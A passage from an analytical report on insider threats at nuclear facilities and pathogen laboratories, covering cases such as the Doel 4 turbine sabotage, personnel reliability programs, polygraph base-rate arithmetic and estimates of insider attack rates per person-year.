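Two other incidents did less damage, and the public evidence about both is limited. In 1992 Oleg Savchuk, a programmer at the Ignalina nuclear power plant in Lithuania, allegedly infected one of its computer systems with a virus. The authorities arrested him, and there is no public evidence that the virus damaged the reactors. He reportedly said he wanted to draw attention to weak computer security. If so, his motive resembled the one Bunn and Sagan attribute to Bruce Ivins.

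In 2012, while the San Onofre nuclear plant in California was shut down, its operator found a fault that would have made an emergency diesel generator fail if it had been needed. These generators power safety equipment if the plant loses electricity from the grid. The operator told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors, that an internal investigation had found "evidence of potential tampering".

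Bunn and Sagan suggest that someone was sending a message to management. This is plausible because the company had announced large job cuts a few months earlier, but nobody has publicly identified a culprit. The word "potential" also allows for a maintenance error.

### Doel 4

The most expensive recent case remains unsolved. On August 5, 2014, the Doel 4 reactor in Belgium shut down automatically after someone drained the lubricating oil from the steam turbine that drives its electricity generator. The turbine is in the non-nuclear part of the plant, and the reactor was not damaged. It restarted on December 19, according to *Doel 4*, a statement by the plant's operator, Electrabel.

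Estimates of the cost vary because they cover different things. Business Recorder put the cost of repairing the turbine at €30 million. BRF, a Belgian broadcaster, put the combined cost of repairs and lost operating time at almost €140 million.

Investigators concluded that the saboteur was an employee or subcontractor with a legitimate reason to be in the area. But there were too many possible suspects, because some important places had no cameras and the plant had not properly limited each person's access card to the areas they needed to enter. More than five years later, the police released a composite portrait of a man and were still asking for the public's help, according to The Brussels Times' *Police call for witnesses to identify man suspected of sabotaging nuclear reactor*.

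After seven years, the investigating magistrate closed the inquiry into the sabotage at Doel 4 without charging anyone. According to The Brussels Times' *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion*, federal prosecutors still had to decide whether there was enough evidence to send certain people to court. BRF reports that the authorities closed the file in 2022 and that the sabotage was still unexplained in August 2024. The reactor returned to the grid in October 2025 to run for another ten years (The Brussels Times' *Doel 4 nuclear reactor officially reconnected to Belgium's electricity grid* (2025)).

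Several months after the sabotage of Doel 4, Vandoren, a Belgian official, said that investigators were focusing on terrorism, according to VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism*. Prosecutors would neither confirm nor exclude this. In a book published ten years after the sabotage, the Belgian energy expert Alex Polfliet argued that Doel had had a serious security problem. He pointed out that two employees had left for Syria in 2012 to join the Islamic State, and that after the sabotage the plant had dismissed workers, reportedly about 60, over security concerns.

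The other main theory is that an employee had a grudge against management. Someone had already tried to sabotage pumps at the plant in the preceding weeks, and investigators found locks filled with glue. Repeated disruption like this seems more typical of an angry worker than of a terrorist group. Nobody claimed responsibility, as a terrorist group probably would have. A grudge therefore seems somewhat more likely, but the culprit has not been identified, so any account of the motive is a guess.

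After the sabotage, Electrabel installed many more cameras, added locks, barred staff from certain areas and tightened access controls. The plant also began requiring at least two people to be present in strategic areas. These measures would make another saboteur easier to identify, even if they did not deter one.

### Laboratories, power plants and fuel factories

These incidents should not be combined with the Los Alamos spy cases into a single rate, because the workforces are so different. Staff who work on warheads at American laboratories need a federal security clearance. Power plant operators generally vet workers themselves under the regulator's rules, and they bring in many temporary workers for construction and maintenance.

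Two of the seven nuclear insider cases that Camp and Williams compare involved temporary contractors, Wilkinson and David Learned Dale. Dale worked for a subcontractor at a General Electric fuel factory in North Carolina. In January 1979, a few months before his job was due to end, he took uranium powder from a store he had no permission to enter, then tried to extort money from the company. His brother said that the prospect of losing the job had depressed him. This kind of factory handles uranium that is not enriched enough for a bomb, so Dale's theft was much less dangerous than Smirnov's, though both men wanted money.

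Five of the seven cases had a financial motive, and the post-Soviet economic collapse contributed to three of them. A theft rate from Russia in the 1990s would therefore be a poor guide to a well-paid workforce in a stable country. Smirnov said that nobody at Luch would have thought of stealing uranium while salaries were reliable.

The best-known American count of sabotage also comes from power plants. According to Bunn and Sagan, an NRC study identified "32 possibly deliberate damaging acts" from 1974 to 1980, or four to five a year, at 24 sites with reactors operating or under construction. The study attributed most of the acts to insiders.

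Some of the 32 may have been accidents, and one person may have been responsible for more than one. Construction sites also employ many people who will never work near an operating reactor. The count predates 1991, when the NRC began requiring power plants to run a full program of background checks. It is good evidence that deliberate damage was a recurring problem at American reactor sites, but it is little help in estimating how often cleared weapons scientists turn to sabotage.

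### What they could have done and what they intended

Bunn and Sagan think many acts of nuclear sabotage were meant to send a message to management rather than to spread radioactivity. They include Koeberg among these, although Wilkinson's message was for the South African government. He chose to attack before the plant was operating, which is strong evidence that he did not want to cause a nuclear disaster.

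The choice of target is weaker evidence of intent at Doel. The saboteur damaged the non-nuclear part of the plant, but may not have had access to anything more dangerous. Bunn and Sagan say the sabotage was not intended to release radiation. They are probably right, but the claim is a strong one because nobody has identified the saboteur.

If most saboteurs want to embarrass or punish someone, a count of incidents greatly overstates how many insiders want to kill on a large scale. The size of the overstatement is uncertain because the numbers are so small. Even if 9 percent of all such acts were attempts at mass harm, there would be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none among 32 (0.91^32 ≈ 0.05). Finding none among the 32 American acts would therefore suggest that such attempts are a small minority, but could not show that they are as rare as one in a hundred.

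Evidence about terrorist groups also suggests that nuclear insiders who want mass harm are rare. Bunn and Sagan cite research by Thomas Hegghammer and Andreas Daehli, who found few mentions of nuclear tactics in jihadist writings and none of using nuclear insiders. No jihadists are known to have actively recruited such insiders for theft or sabotage.

Incident counts can also miss dangerous people. Ilyass Boughalab passed a security review in 2009 and had access to a vital area at Doel. In late 2012 he left to fight in Syria, and a Belgian court later convicted him of belonging to a terrorist group. He had been gone for well over a year when someone sabotaged the turbine, and there is no evidence that he ever harmed the plant. A count of nuclear sabotage would therefore omit him, even though he may for some time have had the access a saboteur would need.

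Access alone might not have been enough for a catastrophe. Reactors have several layers of safety equipment, and disabling one backup generator does not by itself release radiation. Smirnov had only a fraction of the uranium needed for a bomb. But these insiders showed that authorised access could be enough to bomb a nuclear plant, shut down a reactor for months or carry bomb-grade uranium home from work. Someone with worse intentions could have started from the same position. Similarly, if an AI employee tampered with a model's training as a protest, someone with worse intentions could have used the same access.

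An insider's intentions matter less in theft than in sabotage. Wilkinson could limit the harm by choosing when to attack, but Smirnov would have had no control over the uranium he stole once he sold it. A count of only those insiders who wanted to kill would exclude Smirnov, even though a buyer might have wanted to kill.

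## Personnel reliability programs: how they work and what they miss

American nuclear weapons sites and some pathogen laboratories run personnel reliability programs, which screen people before they get access to dangerous material and keep assessing them afterwards. The armed forces and the Department of Energy each have a program for nuclear weapons, and the Army began one for its pathogen laboratories in 2003. These programs remove many people who are unfit for dangerous work, but they are much worse at finding the very few who intend harm.

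### The military's nuclear program

The armed forces' Personnel Reliability Program covers people whose jobs involve nuclear weapons or the systems that control them. The President and the Bomb's *DOD Instruction 5210.42* lists the basic requirements. Each person must be a US citizen, hold a security clearance, be fully qualified for the post and undergo a new investigation every five years. A certifying official must also verify that the person is reliable.

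According to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025), the official starts with the candidate's security clearance investigation, then reviews personnel and health records and interviews the candidate. Everyone in the program is subject to drug tests, and people in certain nuclear command posts also face random polygraph tests about espionage. After certification, the official and others must keep the person under "frequent and consistent" observation. Members must report problems they notice in themselves or their colleagues.

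The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), a manual last amended in 2022, sets the rules for all the services, but each applies them through its own instructions. The U.S. Air Force revised the procedures in its instruction, also titled *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program*, so that officials could decide more efficiently, and it asks commanders to get in touch if any part of the instruction impedes their mission. This is sensible if the old paperwork did little for security, but the people who judge reliability also work in organisations that need to fill the posts.

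### What decertifications measure

Commanders can suspend someone from nuclear duties while they investigate doubts about that person's reliability. Decertification goes further and removes the person's approval. In the mid-1970s the armed forces decertified roughly 5,000 of about 120,000 people a year, or around 4 percent. Drug abuse was the most common reason, and others included alcohol abuse, mental illness, negligence and criminal convictions.

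These figures count people judged unfit for nuclear duty, whether or not they meant harm. A guard who drinks heavily is dangerous near a nuclear weapon even if he is loyal, and the program is right to remove him. The nuclear forces decertified about one person for every 25 person-years, or thousands a year, which is too many for all of them to have been spies or saboteurs. The figures also depend on the standards in force. A service that tests for drugs more often will probably decertify more people even if nobody's behaviour has changed. A spy who stays sober and works hard may never be decertified.

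Certified people have also committed murder. Schouten (2019), in *NC3 Insider Threats*, summarises Herbert Abrams's 1991 study of the Bangor submarine base in Washington State, which then housed 1,700 nuclear weapons. Just over a fifth of its 5,000 service members were in the reliability program. Within one year, certified members were responsible for one suicide, one murder-suicide and two murders.

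Four violent people among roughly 1,000 in a year is alarming, but it is not a reliable rate because Abrams chose cases that showed the program failing. None of the four was trying to steal or use a nuclear weapon, so they were not insiders in the sense that matters here, but their cases show that certification could miss people who were about to kill.

Peer reporting can fail on a larger scale. In 2014 the Air Force disclosed that dozens of nuclear missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on proficiency tests or known about the cheating and not reported it. These officers were certified as reliable and had a duty to report one another. Once cheating had become normal, reporting it would have meant turning in many of their friends and possibly themselves.

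### The Human Reliability Program

Civilians and contractors at the nuclear weapons laboratories and plants come under a separate regulation, the Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program. It covers anyone with access to Category I nuclear material, which broadly means enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium for a bomb. It also covers people who work on, guard or transport nuclear explosives, and people who know the weak points in how nuclear shipments are protected. Managers can nominate other posts whose holders could do comparable damage.

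A candidate needs a "Q" clearance, the department's highest, and must pass four reviews:

- The supervisor considers how the person behaves at work. Warning signs include deceit, threats, repeated financial irresponsibility, hostility to colleagues and unusual stress.
- Doctors and psychologists assess the person's physical and mental health. According to the Department of Energy's *What Is the HRP?*, the psychological evaluation includes a written or similar test every third year.
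- A management official considers those findings together with the results of drug and alcohol tests, and recommends whether to certify.
- A security specialist reviews the person's security file.

Members go through the whole process again every year. They take at least one random drug test and one random alcohol test every 12 months, and people with nuclear explosive duties may not drink in the eight hours before scheduled work. Anyone who has used a hallucinogen in the past five years is ineligible.

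Some posts also require a counterintelligence evaluation. Under the rule in force in 2012, this evaluation "includes a polygraph examination" (Department of Energy (2012)), but under the current rule it only may include one. The evaluation matters because the rest of the program mostly assesses reliability rather than loyalty. The regulation defines reliability as the ability to follow safety and security rules, and a disciplined spy might follow nearly all of them.

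Members must report any sign of unreliability in a colleague, and must immediately tell the program's medical staff about any condition of their own that requires medication or treatment. When a concern arises, officials can temporarily remove someone from sensitive work and reinstate them once they meet the requirements again. If the concern remains, the department can revoke the certification, and the employee can ask for a hearing. The Department of Energy's *Human Reliability Program* (2018), which introduced the regulation's current text, clarified the procedures and burden of proof at these hearings. Officials must also resolve any doubt about eligibility against the employee, which means the department has chosen to exclude some reliable people to keep out more unreliable ones.

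### The two-person rule

Nuclear forces supplement these judgments with the two-person rule. At least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon or certain critical components, and each must know enough about the task to recognise if the other does something wrong.

The main advantage of the two-person rule is that nobody has to predict who will become dangerous. It gives some protection against a spy, a saboteur and a guard having a breakdown, even if all three have passed every review. It would also have made a difference at Fort Detrick, where Bruce Ivins spent long evenings alone near the anthrax. The rule is weak against conspirators, and it can also fail when the second person is bored, junior or too trusting to object. It also requires more staff.

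Before managers add a new post to the Human Reliability Program, the Department of Energy's regulation requires them to check whether tighter physical or administrative controls would make the addition unnecessary. If such controls are practicable, managers must use them. This is a good order of priorities, because restricting people's actions is usually easier than predicting them.

### Checking people who work with pathogens

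Anyone in the United States who wants access to select agents must pass a Security Risk Assessment, in which the FBI searches databases for disqualifying facts such as a serious criminal conviction. By 2009 the government had processed 31,349 applications and rejected 192, or 0.6 percent, according to *Issues Related to Personnel Reliability*, a chapter of a 2009 National Academies report on pathogen research. Rejected applicants could appeal only over a factual error. Fifty-eight appealed and 22 succeeded, so at least 11 percent of the rejections appear to have rested on a mistake.

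The low number of rejections, 192, could mean that the check was too lenient or that laboratories had already weeded out ineligible people before submitting names. Nobody knew how many dangerous people were among the applicants, so the report concluded that the low rejection rate could not show that the process was flawed. For the same reason, the rate can't show that the process worked.

The 31,349 applications also can't be treated as a count of people with access. Approval lasted five years at the time, so people who stayed in the field had to apply again, while others left soon after they were approved. Dividing a count of insiders by 31,349 would therefore not give a rate per person or per person-year.

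The assessment was deliberately narrow. Having been committed to a mental institution disqualified a person, but having bipolar disorder or depression, or having entered hospital voluntarily, did not. Past drug use counted only if it had led to a serious conviction. The assessment did not include a credit check. After approval, the FBI continued to search some databases and could receive an automatic notice when an approved person was arrested, but a database would not show that a scientist had become paranoid or bitter.

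The Army's reliability program went further, applying medical reviews and continuing evaluation to staff at laboratories like Ivins's. Ivins still kept his access for about five years after the program began. If the FBI was right about him, the program certified him after he had already committed murder. Better screening in 2003 would have come too late for his victims, but it might have prevented any further attack.

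### The 2009 debate

The FBI's conclusion about Ivins prompted several official reviews of laboratory security. The main question was whether the government should impose a formal reliability program on every laboratory with select agents, including those at universities. The case for doing so was that a person can change a great deal in five years, and that the relevant information about Ivins concerned his mental state rather than his criminal record.

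Opponents worried that scientists would leave the field, and saw little evidence that the programs worked. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, concluded that the evidence was too weak to justify the burden of a national program. The National Academies committee also wanted to keep the existing check. It recommended that appeals consider the circumstances of an offence, because a single disqualifying fact, however old, led to permanent exclusion. It thought most of the effort should go into training, good management and ways for people to report concerns about themselves or others.

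The committee considered adding credit checks, since some spies act for money. It decided against them because no level of debt separates risky people from safe ones. Many students owe large sums, and foreign scientists may have no American credit history. Motives also seemed to be changing. In a study of about 170 American spies, money was the sole motive for 74 percent of the 1980s group but only 7 percent of those who began after 1990. That 7 percent was one person, so the exact figure means little, but divided loyalties had clearly become more important.

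The committee was more open to drug tests for people who work with the most dangerous pathogens, if the government first divided the select agents by risk. The government has done so since 2012, placing the most dangerous agents in a category called Tier 1. Laboratories that hold these agents must assess the suitability of their staff before granting access and continue to assess them afterwards. Approval under the Security Risk Assessment now lasts three years at most. The result is a compromise in which the riskiest laboratories need something like a reliability program but have some freedom to design their own.

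### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Every screening method has trouble with rare events. A 2003 study by the National Research Council, quoted by the National Academies committee, shows why. The Department of Energy requested the study after it began giving polygraph tests to some weapons laboratory staff in response to the Wen Ho Lee case.

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees, ten are spies. Everyone takes a polygraph test with an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The examiners can choose how suspicious a result must be before someone fails. Lowering that threshold catches more spies but also fails more loyal employees.

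| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | about 40 |
| Total who fail | 1,606 | about 42 |
| Share of those failing who are spies | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |

At the sensitive setting, 8 of the 1,606 people who fail are spies, or about one in 200. Investigators would have to examine 1,598 loyal employees to find them, and would still miss the other two spies. At the strict setting, about one in 21 of those who fail is a spy. That list is much more manageable, but eight of the ten spies pass and have that result on record.

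Overall accuracy is a nearly useless measure when almost everyone is innocent. The strict setting classifies more than 99.5 percent of the employees correctly, but an examiner who passed everyone without using the machine would classify 99.9 percent correctly.

The same calculation works for any warning sign. Let p be the share of employees who are spies, s the share of spies who fail the test, and f the share of loyal employees who fail. The chance that someone who fails is a spy is

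ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

Suppose one employee in 1,000 is a spy. At the sensitive setting, 80 percent of spies and 16 percent of other employees fail the test, so about 0.5 percent of those who fail are spies. If only one employee in 10,000 were a spy, that share would fall to 0.05 percent, or one in 2,000. When spies are rarer, someone who fails is less likely to be a spy, even though the test is just as accurate.

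The test still has some value. Failing at the sensitive setting raises the chance that a person is a spy fivefold, and failing at the strict setting raises it almost fiftyfold. Combined with a second, independent source of evidence, a failed test might justify a serious investigation. The prospect of a polygraph may also deter some spies from applying or persuade people to confess, even if the machine does not work. The 2003 study recognised these benefits but concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees.

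The calculation also assumes that spies do not adapt. Bunn and Sagan point out that Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed his polygraph tests. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who also spied for Moscow, avoided career moves that he knew would require a polygraph.

Psychological tests have the same problem with rare events, and they may also measure the wrong thing. Integrity tests predict ordinary misconduct such as petty theft reasonably well, but no research links their results to espionage or terrorism. Research has generally found that mental illness is no more common among terrorists than among other people. Any of these tests could make a laboratory less safe if managers trusted the results and relaxed other precautions.

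### Nidal Hasan and Sharif Mobley

Screening catches so few dangerous people that much depends on what colleagues notice later, whether they report it, and whether anyone acts on their reports.

On November 5, 2009, Army psychiatrist Nidal Hasan opened fire at Fort Hood, Texas, on soldiers preparing to deploy to Afghanistan, killing 13 people and wounding dozens. For years he had told colleagues and supervisors that suicide bombing could be justified, and he had defended Osama bin Laden. The FBI had also intercepted emails between him and a foreign terrorist, reportedly the preacher Anwar al-Awlaki.

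Bunn and Sagan, drawing on research by the political scientist Amy Zegart, describe why the Army failed to act on Hasan. Removing an officer was slow and troublesome, psychiatrists were in short supply, and some officers feared that disciplining a Muslim for his opinions would look like discrimination. Hasan was also about to move from the Walter Reed medical centre in Washington to Fort Hood, so if his superiors did nothing, another command would soon be responsible for him. Army slang has a term, "packaged for export", for giving a poor performer good reviews so that another command will take him.

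The Army's filing system made this easier. Each post kept detailed records of an officer's behaviour and destroyed them when he left. The formal evaluations that followed him contained little more than standard yes-or-no answers and an overall rating. All of Hasan's evaluations were positive, although he was bad at his job.

Those evaluations then misled the FBI. Its San Diego office, which had found the emails, wanted an investigation, but the Washington office had jurisdiction and considered the matter less urgent. An official there read Hasan's evaluations and decided that the emails were probably part of a research project. Nobody interviewed Hasan or his colleagues. Neither office monitored his later messages, and each believed that the other was doing so.

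Sharif Mobley's case was different because the warnings apparently never reached anyone in authority. Between 2002 and 2008 he carried supplies and did maintenance at five American nuclear power plants, where he could move around without an escort except in the most sensitive areas. He called non-Muslim co-workers "infidels" and told some members of his union to look out if a holy war came. The rules required workers to report suspicious behaviour, but it seems none of those union members did. Yemeni authorities arrested him in March 2010 for alleged involvement with al-Qaeda, and he allegedly shot a guard while trying to escape.

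Mobley's case is more useful for understanding his co-workers than nuclear sabotage, because there is no evidence that he harmed any of the plants. His co-workers may have taken his remarks as jokes, or may not have wanted a fellow union member to lose his job. Schouten describes a survey at a large energy organisation which found that people were less likely to intervene when the person concerned was senior to them, when they doubted their report would stay confidential, and when they did not understand the reporting process. Many were also unsure whether they had interpreted what they saw correctly.

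More drug testing would not have solved this problem, because a drug test would not have revealed Mobley's opinions. Power plants have their own fitness-for-duty programs, and NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposes to test most employees for drugs less often.

### Did 97 percent of saboteurs give warning?

Bunn and Sagan cite a study in which 97 percent of insiders who sabotaged their employers' computer systems had already caused concern among supervisors or co-workers. This seems to show that warning signs are nearly always there.

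The figure comes from *The “Big Picture” of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures* (Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak, 2008), which examined 30 cases, so 97 percent means 29 people. The researchers chose the 30 cases from a set of 49 because their files had enough information for the study. Files that describe behaviour in detail are more likely to include something worrying, so this choice probably raised the percentage.

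The larger set gives a lower figure. In the U.S. Secret Service and CERT's *Insider Threat Study*, 80 percent of the 49 saboteurs had come to somebody's attention because of their behaviour. In 97 percent of those cases, the people who noticed included someone at work, so about 78 percent of all the saboteurs had been noticed at work. Both studies happen to contain the number 97, and the two figures are easily confused. Schouten, for example, applies the 97 percent to all 49 cases.

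Even the 78 percent figure is unimpressive, because most of the warning signs appear in almost any large workplace. They included lateness, mood swings, arguments with colleagues, poor hygiene and breaches of the dress code. More specific signs were less common. Only 31 percent of the saboteurs had a disciplinary record, and 20 percent had directly threatened to harm the organisation or someone in it.

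Neither study counted how many harmless employees showed the same signs, and the panel's study of Ivins had the same gap. Suppose again that there are ten saboteurs among 10,000 employees, and that 97 percent of the saboteurs and 20 percent of the harmless employees have worried a colleague. About 2,008 people will have caused concern, and fewer than ten of them will be saboteurs. That is one in 207, slightly worse than the sensitive polygraph. If only 5 percent of harmless employees had caused concern, the figure would be one in 52. If 97 percent had, employees who caused concern would be no more likely than anyone else to be saboteurs.

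Investigators who already know that a man destroyed his employer's files will read his angry emails and bad moods as warning signs, but nobody writes a case file about an equally moody colleague who did no harm. A fair test would mix the saboteurs' records with those of ordinary employees and ask reviewers who did not know which were which to pick out the saboteurs. Moore and colleagues warned that their method could not support confident generalisations about other cases.

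In its report, the National Academies committee argued that attackers usually give signals before they act, and that trained colleagues could detect many of them. The first claim is probably true, but the evidence comes largely from studies of attackers, so it cannot show how many false alarms trained colleagues would raise.

The objection is weaker when the signs are rare and specific. Hasan defended suicide bombing to his colleagues and wrote to a terrorist preacher, and few harmless Army officers do both. His superiors did not need hindsight to see that something was wrong. A sensible program would therefore treat threats, contact with terrorists and attempts to get around security much more seriously than lateness and scruffy clothes.

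The response to a report also matters. If only one report in 200 is correct, dismissing everyone who is reported would be intolerable. If a report leads instead to a conversation with a manager or an offer of help, the 199 people wrongly reported may be no worse off, and some may be better off. Many of the IT saboteurs had serious grievances, and 92 percent attacked after a setback at work such as dismissal, demotion or a dispute. Treating people decently at such moments might prevent some attacks without the need to identify the attacker in advance.

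Closing former employees' accounts might also help. In the larger study, 59 percent of the saboteurs no longer worked for the organisation they attacked, and most attacks used remote access. A reliability program that covers only current staff would have missed most of these people at the time of their attacks.

Computers may be able to monitor staff more continuously than colleagues can. Baweja, Barr and Murphy (2026), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Insider Threat Mitigation*, consider using AI for this at nuclear sites. They think it might find patterns that people miss, but warn that there is little data on real insiders and that such systems threaten privacy and fairness. The scarcity of data is a particularly serious obstacle because a system trained on only a few real cases may learn to detect unusual people instead of dangerous ones, and it could flag them much faster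 than any manager.

### Costs to recruitment, privacy and treatment

Wrongly rejecting someone as a security risk does more harm when qualified people are scarce. A laboratory may have only a handful of candidates who can run a particular experiment, and they have usually spent years in training before anyone assesses their security risk. Schouten lists low certification rates among the problems of the American nuclear workforce, along with an ageing staff and competition from private employers. He fears that shortages could lead officials to lower their standards. If he is right, a very strict program could lose part of its benefit by making those shortages worse.

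Intrusive screening might also create the resentment it is meant to detect. A wrongly rejected scientist may stay in the same small research community, and even people who pass may feel badly treated. However, the National Academies committee found no clear evidence that screening changes how successful applicants later behave. The effect on recruitment is also hard to measure, because people it deters may never apply.

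Personnel reliability programs reduce their members' privacy. Members of the Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program sign waivers that let officials collect and share information about them. They take random drug and alcohol tests, discuss their mental health with a department-approved psychologist, and accept that colleagues have a duty to report them. These demands are reasonable for someone who works on nuclear warheads, but harder to justify for a graduate student who occasionally enters a room containing a less dangerous pathogen. This is the best argument for applying the strictest rules to only a few posts.

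The most worrying drawback is that people may avoid treatment. A member who becomes depressed must tell the program's medical staff as soon as the condition requires medication or treatment, and may then lose access to work their career depends on. If members avoid treatment so that they have nothing to report, the staff would know least about the people who need help most, and those people would be sicker than if the program did not exist.

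This danger has to be weighed against the example of Ivins, who sought treatment but whose laboratory learned too little about it. Requiring him to disclose more might have led officials to remove him, or it might have kept him from seeing psychiatrists at all. The National Academies committee favoured making it safe to come forward, arguing that employees are more likely to seek help if it will not end their careers. It noted that industry normally returns people to safety-sensitive jobs after treatment. The Human Reliability Program's provision for temporary removal and reinstatement allows for this in principle. Whether it works depends on how often people get their jobs back and whether their colleagues know it.

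## How often insiders appear: estimates from the cases

The insiders in the main laboratory and nuclear cases had little in common except their access. The table compares ten of them. The last column gives the number of people with similar access, where there is a usable figure.

| Insider | Act | Motive | Service before first known act | Detection lag | People with similar access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
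| Bruce Ivins (alleged) | Anthrax attack | Fear for his vaccine work, or revenge | 21 years | 6–7 years | 14 in the weeks around the mailings |
| Klaus Fuchs | Espionage | Communism | Under 1 year | 8 years | Part of a staff that peaked at 2,000–4,000 |
| Theodore Hall | Espionage | Political belief | 9 months | 6 years | As for Fuchs |
| David Greenglass | Espionage | Communism, some money | Under 1 year | 5½ years | As for Fuchs, with narrower access |
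| Oscar Seborer | Espionage | Communism | Unknown | 10 years | As for Greenglass |
| Wen Ho Lee | Copying secret files | Backing up his work, he said | 15 years | 5 years | Unknown |
| Leonid Smirnov | Theft of uranium | Money | Over 25 years | 5 months | Unknown |
| Rodney Wilkinson | Bombing a power plant | Opposition to apartheid | Two spells as a contractor | 13 years, when he told his story | Unknown |
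| Doel 4 saboteur | Draining turbine oil | Unknown | Unknown | Still unidentified | Unknown |
| Diane Thompson | Infecting co-workers in Texas | Unclear | Unknown | About 1 year | Unknown |

Thompson, a laboratory technician, poisoned the pastries in 1996. A grand jury indicted her in 1997, and she received a 20-year prison sentence in 1998. Only the Doel 4 saboteur remains unidentified.

Routine workplace monitoring identified none of the ten. Among the nine whose names are known, the median time to detection was about six years. That is probably longer than usual, because spies who last for years do more damage and become better known than those caught early.

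A broader survey for the Defense Department, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017), supports this. It examined 209 Americans who spied or tried to between 1947 and 2015. The authorities intercepted 54 before they passed anything on, and another 38 spied for less than a year. Only 56, or 27 percent, spied for five years or more. These figures measure how long people spied, so detection could have taken longer for anyone who stopped before the authorities found out.

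Some insiders went undetected for many years. Cuban intelligence recruited Marta Velazquez, later a lawyer for several US government agencies, in 1983. The FBI learned about her only in 2002, from a spy she had recruited, and the public did not hear of her until 2013.

The cases also differ in how long people had worked before they did harm. Hall and Greenglass began spying within a year of arriving at Los Alamos, but Ivins, Lee and Smirnov had each been in their jobs for at least 15 years. Herbig found that just over half of the Americans who began spying after 1990 were 40 or older. In a rate per person-year, a newcomer's first year and a veteran's twentieth count as equally risky, so the rate could mislead if applied to a workforce much younger, or much newer to the job, than the one it came from.

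### One attack in biodefense

There is no good count of Americans with access to dangerous pathogens before 2003, when the Federal Select Agent Program began. At the end of 2024 the program had 8,902 people approved for access. If the number was about the same for all 22 years from 2003 to 2024, people with approval accumulated roughly 196,000 person-years of access.

The anthrax letters came before 2003, so an estimate that includes them has to start earlier. If an average of 4,000 people had access from 1990 to 2002, those 13 years add 52,000 person-years, for a total of about 250,000. One attack in 250,000 person-years is a rate of 4 per million.

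The average of 4,000 people before 2003 is a guess, but the rate does not depend heavily on it. An average of 2,000 would give 4.5 per million, and an average of 12,000 would give 2.8. The program also covers people who work only with diseases of crops or livestock. An agricultural agency leads oversight of 37 of the 230 registered organisations, and leaving out the staff of those 37 would raise the rate somewhat.

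A much larger uncertainty comes from having only one attack to count. With slightly different luck there might have been none, or three. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events, gives a 95 percent interval of 0.025 to 5.57 for the expected number of attacks over the whole period. There was a 2.5 percent chance of seeing at least one attack if the true value was at the low end, and the same chance of seeing no more than one if it was at the high end. Dividing by 250,000 person-years gives a range of about 0.1 to 22 attacks per million person-years, a more than 200-fold difference.

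### When nothing has happened

If an outsider sent the anthrax letters, the number of insider attacks in biodefense falls from one to zero. The best estimate of the rate would then also be zero, but an attack would still be possible, and the rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate. If the true rate is r, the chance of going n person-years without an attack is e^(−rn). This chance falls to 5 percent when rn is about 3, so n person-years without an attack are good evidence that the rate is below about 3/n.

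If no biodefense insider sent the letters, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 divided by 250,000, or 12 per million. The upper limit of 22 for one attack uses a slightly stricter standard, because it allows a 2.5 percent chance of error rather than 5 percent. At 5 percent, it would be 19. So ruling out an insider would lower the upper limit only from 19 to 12. Even if Ivins was innocent, another insider may well have been responsible, and the count would still be one.

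The Federal Select Agent Program knows of no deaths among laboratory workers, and no illness or death among the public, from work with select agents in regulated laboratories since 2003. No attack like the anthrax letters has come to light in that time either. By the rule of three, zero attacks in 196,000 person-years gives an upper limit of about 15 per million person-years. This is well above the estimate of 4 per million that includes the letters, so the absence of known attacks since 2003 cannot show that the FBI's checks have made attacks less likely.

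No laboratory insider is publicly known to have stolen a complete nuclear weapon. The upper limit on the rate of such thefts depends on how many person-years laboratory staff have accumulated, for which there is no reliable total. With no thefts, the limit would be 30 per million person-years if the total were 100,000, and 3 per million if it were one million. For military personnel, the armed forces' reliability program covered about 120,000 people in the mid-1970s, and ten years at that size without a theft would give a limit of 2.5 per million.

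These limits are informative mainly for people who had the opportunity to steal a weapon. Laboratory staff design warheads and study their parts, but a separate plant assembles the weapons and the armed forces keep them. If someone never goes near a complete weapon, another year in which they don't steal one is very little evidence about theft.

### American spies since 1947

A simple estimate of the espionage rate would divide the roughly 170 known American spies of 1947 to 2007 by the total years that people held security clearances. The National Academies committee put the number of clearance holders at 2.4 million in 2009. If that number had held for all 61 years, the total would be about 146 million person-years, giving a rate of about 1.2 known spies per million person-years.

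That rate is too high, partly because the 2.4 million figure was far too low. The figure came from the GAO and left out some intelligence staff. The Federation of American Scientists (2011), which tracks government secrecy, reported that it also missed more than a million other people. The first official count was 4.27 million people with clearances in October 2010. A year later, the government revised that to 4.7 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2012).

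The estimate also includes many spies who had no clearance. Of the 209 people in Herbig's survey, 138 held a clearance when they began, 62 did not, and the status of nine is unknown. Twenty-one of the 62 relied on an accomplice with access. One was Gwendolyn Myers, who transcribed notes and documents that her husband brought home from the State Department for Cuba. Another 16 passed on unclassified information, which can still be an offence.

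Twelve of the 62 had lost their access but used secrets they remembered or had kept. Excluding these twelve is harder to justify because they learned those secrets as insiders, as Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni did at Los Alamos. Including them would raise the total from 138 to 150 and the rate by about 9 percent.

The number of people with clearances has also changed over time. It was about 4.2 million in 1983, according to an estimate that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) cites. GAO's *Information Security* (1989) puts it at about 3.2 million at the end of 1987, and it was roughly the same in 1993. It later peaked at 5.1 million (FAS, *Security-Cleared Population Rises to 5.1 Million*), then fell by 12.3 percent in fiscal year 2014 (FAS, *Security-Cleared Population Declined by 12% Last Year*, 2015).

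The next table uses these figures to estimate a rate for each of Herbig's three periods. The population for 1947 to 1979 is assumed, because there was no systematic count.

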